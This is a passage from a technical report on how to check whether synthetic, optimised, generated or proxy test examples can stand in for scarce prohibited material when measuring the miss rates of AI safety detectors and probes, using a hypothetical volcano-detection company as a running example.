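The detectors used in the check should also differ from one another in the same way as the company's real candidates. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that look up documents to answer questions. When the systems shared a language model and differed only in their retrieval settings, machine-written and human-written questions produced similar rankings. When the systems used different language models, the rankings disagreed substantially, possibly because GPT-4o wrote the machine-written questions in a style that favoured systems using that model. Similarly, substitutes that correctly rank five thresholds for one probe may fail to rank a probe correctly against a separate classifier, especially if the probe reads the source model.

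Testers should also compare the kinds of error. Suppose a geyser detector misses 10 per cent of both the real examples and the substitutes, but it misses the real ones mainly when the steam blends into a white sky and the substitutes mainly when the column is off-centre. The equal miss rates are a coincidence, and fixing either fault would make them differ.

### Synthetic and natural robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how often artificial tests predict natural performance. The study ran 204 image classifiers trained for the ImageNet categories in 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions altered existing photographs, for example with noise, blur, artificial fog or small changes optimised to cause mistakes. The natural conditions used unmodified photographs from new sources, such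 as ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set.

A generally better classifier tends to do better on every test, so raw accuracy can make two tests look more closely related than they are. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues calculated what they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the classifier's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the changed conditions, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary classifiers with the same acc₁ reach under those conditions. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another's falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The second is still more accurate, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5.

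Effective robustness on synthetic images was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for the optimised changes. The optimised changes are the study's closest match to substitutes, although they were designed to move photographs away from the right answer rather than towards a category. The classifiers are now old, and Taori and colleagues did not rule out that particular synthetic tests predict particular natural ones. For example, resistance to optimised changes was the best synthetic predictor of consistency between neighbouring video frames.

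A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), looks more encouraging. It tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing each model's performance on artificially corrupted photographs with its performance on photographs taken in real bad weather or at night.

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
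|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow predicted it best, although it looks different from real snow to a person. Testers therefore can't choose a method of making substitutes by how natural its images look.

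The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw performance, so their correlation of 0.759 probably arises partly because some models are better at everything. In the earlier study too, ordinary classifiers' standard accuracy almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2. There is also some evidence that robustness itself is partly general. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100,000 models in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* and found that models that coped better with one kind of change tended to cope better with others.

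The volcano company should compare the substitutes with a simple baseline it already has, which is each detector's recall on written passages. If that recall predicts the detectors' ranking on real geyser photographs as well as the geyser substitutes do, the substitutes have added nothing to the ranking.

### Carrying the result over to the scarce category

Agreement on geysers and wildfires is useful to the company only if it also holds for eruptions. An average over several categories can be misleading about this. *YourBench* (2025) used language models to write new questions for seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Averaged over the subjects, models' scores on the new and original questions had a correlation of 0.96, and both sets ranked the models in the same order. For individual pairs of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.38. Some of that difference is probably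 noise that averaging removes, but a scarce category is like a single subject, so its scores can't be averaged in this way.

The spread of the gaps across calibration categories is more informative than the average gap. Suppose the company tries its recipe on six categories, and the real miss rate exceeds the substitute miss rate by 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 15 points. If the detector misses 5 per cent of eruption substitutes, a cautious tester would add the worst gap and plan for a real miss rate of 20 per cent. Even if eruptions were drawn from the same pool as the six categories, there would be a one in seven chance that their gap was larger than all six. The tester would need 19 calibration categories to bring that chance down to one in 20.

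Eruptions aren't a randomly chosen category, though, so the testers should choose categories that share whatever makes eruptions hard to detect. Geysers and wildfires are better choices than bicycles, because they also have no fixed outline and people often photograph them from far away through haze. These categories should also be about as common as eruptions in the source model's training data. This is difficult to arrange for prohibited material, which developers may have tried to remove from that data. The testers could imitate that removal by training a small model without any geyser pictures and then trying the recipe on geysers.

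The company can test its idea of closeness by treating each calibration category in turn as the scarce one. If the gap for wildfires predicts the gap for geysers better than the gap for bicycles does, and the same holds for other close pairs, then choosing close categories helps. If not, the company should rely on the whole spread of gaps. This check cannot rule out a problem that affects only eruptions.

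### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a detector catches 27 of 30 real geysers and 29 of 30 substitutes. The difference is not significant on an ordinary significance test, but this doesn't show that the substitutes are as hard as real pictures, because a test with so few pictures could hardly have found a difference. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from recall about 4 points lower on the substitutes than on real pictures to about 17 points higher.

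Researchers often mistakenly claim equivalence because an ordinary test found no significant difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence. The researchers made this mistake in 59 of them.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on those who claim that substitutes match real pictures. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter to them, then run two one-sided tests (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). For a margin of 5 points, one test tries to reject the possibility that substitutes are at least 5 points easier than real pictures, and the other that they are at least 5 points harder. The testers can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, which happens when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. A small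 sample therefore makes equivalence harder to claim, not easier.

The number of pictures needed in each set, if the two recalls are truly equal, is approximately

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / margin²

where *p* is the recall. For a 5 per cent error rate z₁ is 1.645, and for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence, z₂ is 1.282. At 90 per cent recall and a 5-point margin,

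n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 617

so each set needs about 620 examples. A stricter convention for the error rate, used in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, raises this to about 760. If the substitutes are really 2 points easier, the testers need roughly 1,200 in each set, because only 3 points of the margin remain.

A tester who is worried only about substitutes being too easy can run just one of the two tests, which takes fewer examples, about 450 in each set. Making extra substitutes also reduces the number of real examples needed, but even with an unlimited supply of substitutes, the two-sided test needs about 310 real ones. The Internet Watch Foundation's figures for 2024 imply 13 AI-generated abuse videos. With that many real examples, the smallest margin the test could support would be roughly 24 points.

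This test is therefore practical for calibration categories but rarely for the scarce category itself, unless an authorised holder has hundreds of examples. A 5-point margin is fairly generous. If the detector misses 10 per cent of real pictures, substitutes would count as equivalent even if it missed only 6 per cent of them. Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed. Equal overall recall also doesn't show that the detector fails on the same kinds of picture in both sets, so a tester who wants equivalence for each of five kinds needs about 620 examples of each kind.

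### How explosives simulants are qualified

Inspectors can't bring live explosives into an airport terminal to test baggage scanners, so they use simulants, which are harmless materials that share the properties a scanner measures in explosives. A protocol for the US Federal Aviation Administration, written in the 1990s in consultation with the National Research Council, describes how to validate simulants. A laboratory places the live explosive in a bag, scans it ten times and records the readings. It then puts the simulant in the same position in the same bag and scans it ten times on the same machine.

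The protocol accepts the simulant if its readings are not significantly different from the explosive's, which is the error that equivalence testing corrects. If the true averages for some property differed by one standard deviation of the readings, ten scans of each material would miss the difference about 44 per cent of the time. The protocol does usefully reject a simulant whose readings vary significantly more or less than the explosive's. It also requires tests in a representative set of bags if a bag's contents change the explosive's reading instead of simply adding to it. A tester could likewise check substitutes both alone and alongside the kinds of question that users ask.

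The protocol requires live explosives for certification, the test that decides whether a scanner meets the standard. Martz and Crawford report in *Simulants* that no certification testing in the United States uses simulants, and that a 2010 review panel advised against changing this. The panel also wanted sets of simulants to cover the full range of each explosive's properties and the correlations between those properties, which it called "matching clouds to clouds". Martz and Crawford add that each scanner may need its own simulants.

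Lawrence and Van Houten, in *Simulants for Chemical and Explosive Threats*, describe a more thorough process used at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory:

- Verification compares the properties that the scanner relies on, such as density.
- Validation runs the simulant and the explosive side by side through the actual system, including its current software, often enough to compare detection rates.
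- Accreditation establishes that the simulant suits its intended use, for example that it is safe indoors and will last through the test.

Some researchers reportedly used to pick convenient materials simply because those materials set off the alarm. A tester who optimises pictures against the detector's score is doing much the same.

Matching the measured properties doesn't guarantee the same response from every machine. Vahčič, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*, scanned more than 40 explosives over 900 times. They then made solid simulants that matched their targets' density within 1 per cent and effective atomic number (a summary of how a material absorbs X-rays) within 2 per cent. On nine scanner models, six of the simulants set off the alarm in 893 of 945 trials, or 94 per cent. One simulant accounted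 for 37 of the 52 failures, and one scanner flagged it only 3 times in 20.

That scanner may be poor at detecting the real explosive, or the simulant may lack some property that the scanner uses. Vahčič and colleagues give no alarm rates for the live explosives on the nine models, so it is unclear from their results which explanation is correct.

Detector manufacturers keep their detection methods secret, which makes it harder to know what a simulant has to match. In *Simulant Verification and Validation*, a presentation from the US Transportation Security Laboratory, Klueg (2016) proposes giving manufacturers unlabelled scans of explosives and simulants and asking whether they can tell the two apart. Klueg and Masters (2017), in a later version of the presentation, still list as an open question how close two measurements must be to count as equivalent. Buyers often can't check simulants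 themselves. According to the draft of ASTM's *Guide for Development, Verification, Validation, and Documentation of Explosive and Contraband Simulants*, there is "often little evidence" that commercial simulants have the properties their makers claim.

A good simulant needs the property that medical laboratories call commutability. A reference material is commutable if it gives the same response as a patient's sample containing the same amount of the substance, whichever of the compared methods measures it. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of methods. In *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing*, homemade whole-blood samples behaved like patients' blood on three or four of five glucose meters,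 depending on the sample. Commercial control materials and pooled serum failed or gave inconclusive results on all five.

A full comparison is expensive, so laboratories prefer not to repeat it for every new batch. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* suggests testing the old and new batches together with only two or three patient samples, if several conditions hold. The volcano company could probably use a similar shortcut for new geyser substitutes made with the same recipe. A new version of the detector would be more like a new glucose meter, so the company would have to repeat the full comparison.

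## How other kinds of substitute compare

Checking optimised substitutes against natural examples takes so much work that a tester should first consider whether another kind of test would be enough. The volcano company could ask an image generator for eruption pictures, have a speech program read its written passages aloud, or test its detector on a harmless category. It could also send the detector to an organisation that holds real examples. These options differ in whether people can recognise the category, how much of it they cover, whether they are legal, what they cost and how closely their results match those on real data.

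### AI-generated examples

A tester can ask an image generator for "a distant eruption in haze, photographed through a car window" and get a picture within seconds. People will usually recognise what it shows, and the tester can specify conditions that an optimiser would rarely produce. But the tester still has to think of those conditions. A recognisable generated picture of prohibited material is also as illegal as a recognisable optimised one.

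Detectors may also respond differently to generated and real images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used 158 keywords to search a collection of web images and a public gallery of AI-generated images for 11 kinds of unsafe content. Three of the researchers labelled the 12,932 results. They set aside 29 per cent of the generated images and 13 per cent of the web images, mainly because they could not tell whether those images were safe.

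They ran eight classifiers on the rest and gave each an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe. A perfect classifier scores 1. Seven of the classifiers covered sexual images:

| Classifier | F1, web images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
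| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.21. A tester who chose the best classifier on generated images would pick LLaVA, which came sixth out of seven on web images.

Training data explains part of the difference. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and did better on them, while NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real images and did worse on generated ones. Qu and colleagues also noticed that classifiers often misclassified generated images that looked like artworks or combined several small pictures in a grid. To test this, they gave real photographs an increasingly strong oil-painting style or rearranged them into grids, and discarded any whose content had changed. Three classifiers trained on real images generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger or the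 grid finer.

These scores can't be converted into miss rates. An F1 of 0.83 could mean that a classifier misses 5 per cent of unsafe images with many false alarms, or 26 per cent with few. The two collections also contain different pictures, and many people who post in an AI gallery want art rather than imitation photographs. A tester who asks a newer generator for plain phone snapshots would probably see a smaller gap, but would need a calibration category to measure it.

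### Text converted into speech

A company that adds voice to a text system can convert its existing tests to speech. The volcano company could have a text-to-speech program read out its thousands of eruption passages, and each recording would keep its passage's label. This is cheap, and people can easily understand the recordings.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes this approach for a model that accepts speech. The company converted its text safety tests to audio, played them to the model and scored a transcript of each reply. The model gave unsafe replies to 5 per cent of the text tests and 7 per cent of the audio tests. Tests found no difference in its safety behaviour between 27 varied human voices and the system's own voices.

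OpenAI lists three limits of the method. The speech program may convert some text badly, especially equations and code, so an apparent mistake by the model may be a mistake in the recording. Synthetic speech may also differ from what users send, because it can lack their intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. A transcript of the model's reply also leaves out sound effects and changes of voice. The second limit seems to matter in practice, since OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that poor audio quality, noise and echoes made the model's safety behaviour less reliable.

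Developers still convert text tests to speech, and now often add noise. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted two tests of whether a model calls the right software tool. It used three speech programs, male and female voices, and recorded noise from places such as buses and cafés at four volumes. On one test, models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text. Most failures came from mishearing details of a request, not from choosing the wrong kind of action.

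Laskar and colleagues call synthetic speech an "optimistic deployment proxy" and expect spontaneous speech to be harder. If they are right, a failure on converted speech probably indicates a problem on real calls too, but a low miss rate doesn't rule out a higher one on real calls. They did not compare the converted tests with natural recordings, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

Conversion also covers only what people can say. It could test whether the detector catches someone describing an eruption, but not whether it recognises the sound of one. Similarly, the company could print its passages as images of text, but that would test whether the model can read rather than whether it can recognise a volcano in a picture.

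### Harmless proxy categories

A proxy category replaces the scarce category in the test itself, whereas a calibration category is used only to check a method of making substitutes. One proposed defence against AI-generated child sexual abuse material is to remove pictures of children from an image generator's training data. Creţu and colleagues tested this defence using "a child wearing glasses" as the proxy category.

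A child wearing glasses served as the proxy because it has a similar structure to the prohibited category, which combines a child with sexually explicit conduct. An image generator may be able to combine two ideas that it has only seen separately. If a generator trained without most pictures of children can still produce a child wearing glasses, the filter has not removed its ability to put children into new combinations. Human raters could also look at every picture and judge whether it showed the proxy category, which would have been illegal with the real one.

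The researchers trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. After filtering, a user needed at most 12 prompts for a high probability of getting an image of a child wearing glasses, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered generators. Filtering also had side effects, such as making the generators worse at drawing playgrounds.

The experiment gives good evidence that imperfect filtering leaves some ability to depict children. It can't give the corresponding number for abuse material, because glasses may be easier or harder to combine with a child than the prohibited content. Raters can also agree more easily on whether someone is wearing glasses than on whether an image meets the legal definition of sexually explicit conduct.

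A proxy that seems closer to the real category can still mislead. In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) trained a classifier for use on abuse material and tried adding legal adult pornography to its early training. Adding the adult images alone lowered accuracy on abuse material, which may mean that the two kinds of image differ substantially. Many frames in the adult collection were also not sexually explicit by the researchers' definition. Adding both adult images and ordinary photographs did help. Even so, a detector's recall on adult material would be weak evidence of its recall on abuse material.

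### Audio and video benchmarks

Testers working on dangerous but lawful content have more audio and video test data than they did a few years ago. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 37 collections into about 184,000 examples of text, images, audio and video, covering harms such as fraud, hate speech and physical violence. It tests 15 models that judge whether an input is safe. For inputs in a single modality, average recall was 86 per cent for text, 90 per cent for audio and 89 per cent for images, but only 42 per cent for video.

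Even the 42 per cent figure overstates how well the detectors work. Wang and colleagues also replaced inputs with blank pictures, silent recordings and empty video, which a working detector should pass as safe. The two models with the highest video recall, at 100 and 98 per cent, flagged about half of the blank videos. Without those two models, average video recall falls to 31 per cent. One of them, MultiGuard, uses a model's internal representations, much like the volcano company's probe. It passed almost every ordinary video in a separate test of false alarms, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. Any tester using substitutes could add blank inputs with almost no extra work.

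Many of the examples are themselves substitutes for real ones. One of the audio collections is text converted to speech, and some image collections contain AI-generated pictures or pictures of words. The video-only result comes from a collection that extends those methods to video. On another video collection, which pairs each clip with a written question, average recall was 86 per cent. The 42 per cent figure may therefore not predict performance on videos that people film themselves.

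Other researchers compose test examples from several parts. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built 11,024 harmful requests for systems that generate video with sound. The requests cover every combination of two or more of text, image, audio and video. The researchers started from written scenarios, wrote a harmless version of each, and then produced matching images, audio and video. In 1,450 of the requests, each part was harmless alone and only the combination was harmful, so a detector that checks each part separately could miss them all.

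Checking such data takes much human work. Three experts reviewed every AI-generated input in two rounds, judging each part and the whole, and the researchers remade any that did not fit. Jiang and colleagues also compared human and AI judgements of 32,592 videos that the tested systems produced. Three AI judges agreed unanimously on 62 per cent of them, while three human experts agreed on 96 per cent. The AI judges also sometimes missed harm that depended on picture and sound together. Replacing the experts with AI judges would save money but introduce many doubtful labels.

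Neither benchmark lists child sexual abuse material as a category, so they don't help with the content that is hardest to obtain.

### How practitioners check synthetic data

Most developers seem to check synthetic data much less carefully. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 experts in responsible AI. The most common check was scrolling through some examples, which participants called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". A few participants ran small studies with specialists such as doctors.

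Looking at examples can catch obvious faults. One participant who wanted test prompts about various cultural identities found that every response was about tacos, because one example in the instructions mentioned them. But a quick look can't show whether the data match real use. Some participants treated a collection as diverse if it had few duplicates, although a thousand different pictures of ash columns would pass that check. One team kept outputs in which the generating model was more than 90 per cent confident, but recognised that this was circular.

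Participants found it especially hard to say what good data would look like when they had no real data for comparison. Deadlines made the problem worse. One participant told Kapania and colleagues that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now". The interviews mostly concerned text and took place in 2024, so habits may have changed since.

Software engineers have the same difficulty with personal records. Tammisto, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data*, looked for ways to make realistic government records without access to real ones. Their search returned 1,013 publications, but most established methods need real data to start from. Nine approaches came close, but none met every requirement. One requirement, that the records change over time as people marry or have children, would not apply to testing image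 detectors.

### Remote testing on restricted data

A tester may be able to use real examples without holding them. Gutfeter and colleagues worked with NASK-Dyżurnet, a Polish public agency that receives reports of illegal content. The agency kept the images on an isolated server, where the researchers could run their classifiers and see overall results but not look at the restricted images.

The test set contained 7,688 images, of which 4,918 were sexually explicit. The best classifier labelled about 90.2 per cent of them correctly, compared with 64 per cent for a program that labelled every image explicit. The classifier detected only whether an image was explicit, because a separate model in the planned system would estimate the ages of the people shown.

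The researchers couldn't view the images, which made errors hard to explain. They couldn't check whether an apparent miss was really a wrong label, so they looked at false alarms on ordinary photographs, which often showed people with food near their mouths or a bed in the room. They also tried methods that locate body parts, partly because those results are easier to interpret without seeing the image.

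Real data can have gaps too. The collection came mainly from public reports, and only 3 per cent of the people marked in it were boys, compared with 45 per cent girls. One type of abuse image had fewer than 50 examples. Even a detector that caught 50 out of 50 could still have a miss rate of about 6 per cent on that type.

Remote testing is still the most direct way to estimate a miss rate on prohibited material, and the volcano company should prefer it to any substitute if a licensed body holds eruption pictures. The company would have to give that body the main model as well as the probe, since the probe needs the model's activations. Some developers may refuse to share their weights outside the company, and the body may have little material in a new modality.

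### Gaussian probing

Some tests check whether an image generator can make prohibited content, rather than whether a detector can recognise it. People often specialise open generators with adaptors, small files that change some of the generator's weights. A website that hosts adaptors can't legally generate abuse images to test whether an adaptor specialises a generator to produce them. Suriyakumar and colleagues developed Gaussian probing, which examines the generator's activations instead.

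An image generator of this kind starts with random noise and removes it over several steps. The researchers load an adaptor, start from *m* samples of noise, and record the activations at a chosen layer during each of the *T* steps. They then average them:

Φ = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

where νⱼ is the *j*-th noise sample and Hₜ(νⱼ) is the list of activations at step *t*. The process never produces a finished picture. A simple classifier, trained on averages from adaptors with known labels, then predicts whether a new adaptor is specialised for the prohibited category.

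To test whether Gaussian probing detected content or just quirks of particular datasets, the researchers trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the datasets and training settings. For two of three generators, the method could hardly distinguish adaptors trained on two datasets of the same kind but easily distinguished ordinary from pornographic ones. A classifier that read the adaptors' weights directly could often tell any two datasets apart, so it was probably relying on dataset quirks. It also became less accurate when the researchers altered superficial features of adaptors from a public website, but Gaussian probing did not.

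They then tested the method on adaptors specialised for child sexual abuse material. They accessed these adaptors through authorised bodies and did not handle any abuse images. The last column uses the exact form of the rule of three.

| Generator | Abuse adaptors | Caught | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% |
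| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

These limits assume that the adaptors are independent and typical of those in circulation. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the results as near-perfect detection in practice. False alarms would also be a burden. For FLUX.1-dev, the method wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of ordinary adaptors, which would mean about 4,200 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless uploads.

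The researchers considered optimising the noise to make the classifier more accurate, but decided against it because they feared that optimised noise might lead the generator to produce abuse material, and that the attempt itself might be illegal. Anyone who optimises inputs for a prohibited category faces a similar risk.

The volcano company can't use Gaussian probing to find out what its detector misses, because the method tests generators. The method also needs some real examples, which are labelled adaptors.

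### Probes trained on a few examples

A tester with a handful of real examples might use them to build a better detector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) measures how well probes on language models work when trained on only 1 to 10 positive examples. The probes had to recognise spam emails in one task and dishonest answers in the other. Both tasks used only text, and the researchers kept only cases in which the model appeared to know the right answer.

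On average, the probes did better with many negative examples than with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, recall for the five best probes rose by about 9 percentage points on the spam task and about 3 on the honesty task. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains in the probes' overall ability to separate the two classes nearly disappeared.

On the spam task, using a language model to double the number of positive examples raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling them with real examples. Probes trained with a tenfold or twentyfold increase did worse than those trained with smaller increases, probably because they began to learn the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another.

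The "handful" in the title refers to training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the probes on a separate set of examples, half of them positive, which they could build because real spam is plentiful. Their results suggest that the volcano company could train a useful probe on ten eruption pictures, if images behave like text, but they don't show that ten pictures would be enough to measure the probe's miss rate.

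### The options side by side

| Method | Can people recognise the category? | Coverage | Legal for prohibited material? | Cost | Agreement with real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised inputs | Sometimes | Often a few repeated patterns | Not without authorisation, if recognisable | Optimisation, plus human labelling | Untested where data are scarce |
| AI-generated examples | Usually | What the tester names and the generator can draw | Not without authorisation | Seconds per picture, plus labelling | Rankings differed sharply for sexual images (Qu and colleagues) |
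| Text converted to speech | Yes | Spoken content, with limited natural variation | Depends on the text | Low, because labels carry over | Probably too easy; no comparison with natural recordings (Laskar and colleagues) |
| Harmless proxy | Yes | Good for the proxy, unknown for the real category | Yes | Usually low | Unknown; adult images were a poor match for abuse images (Gutfeter and colleagues) |
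| Remote testing | Yes, but only authorised staff may look | Whatever the authorised body has collected | Yes, through that body | A partnership, and errors that are hard to explain | Uses real data |
| Gaussian probing | No picture to recognise | Adaptors, not images | Yes, with authorised access to adaptors | Running the generator on noise | Caught all 126 real adaptors, but does not test detectors (Suriyakumar and colleagues) |
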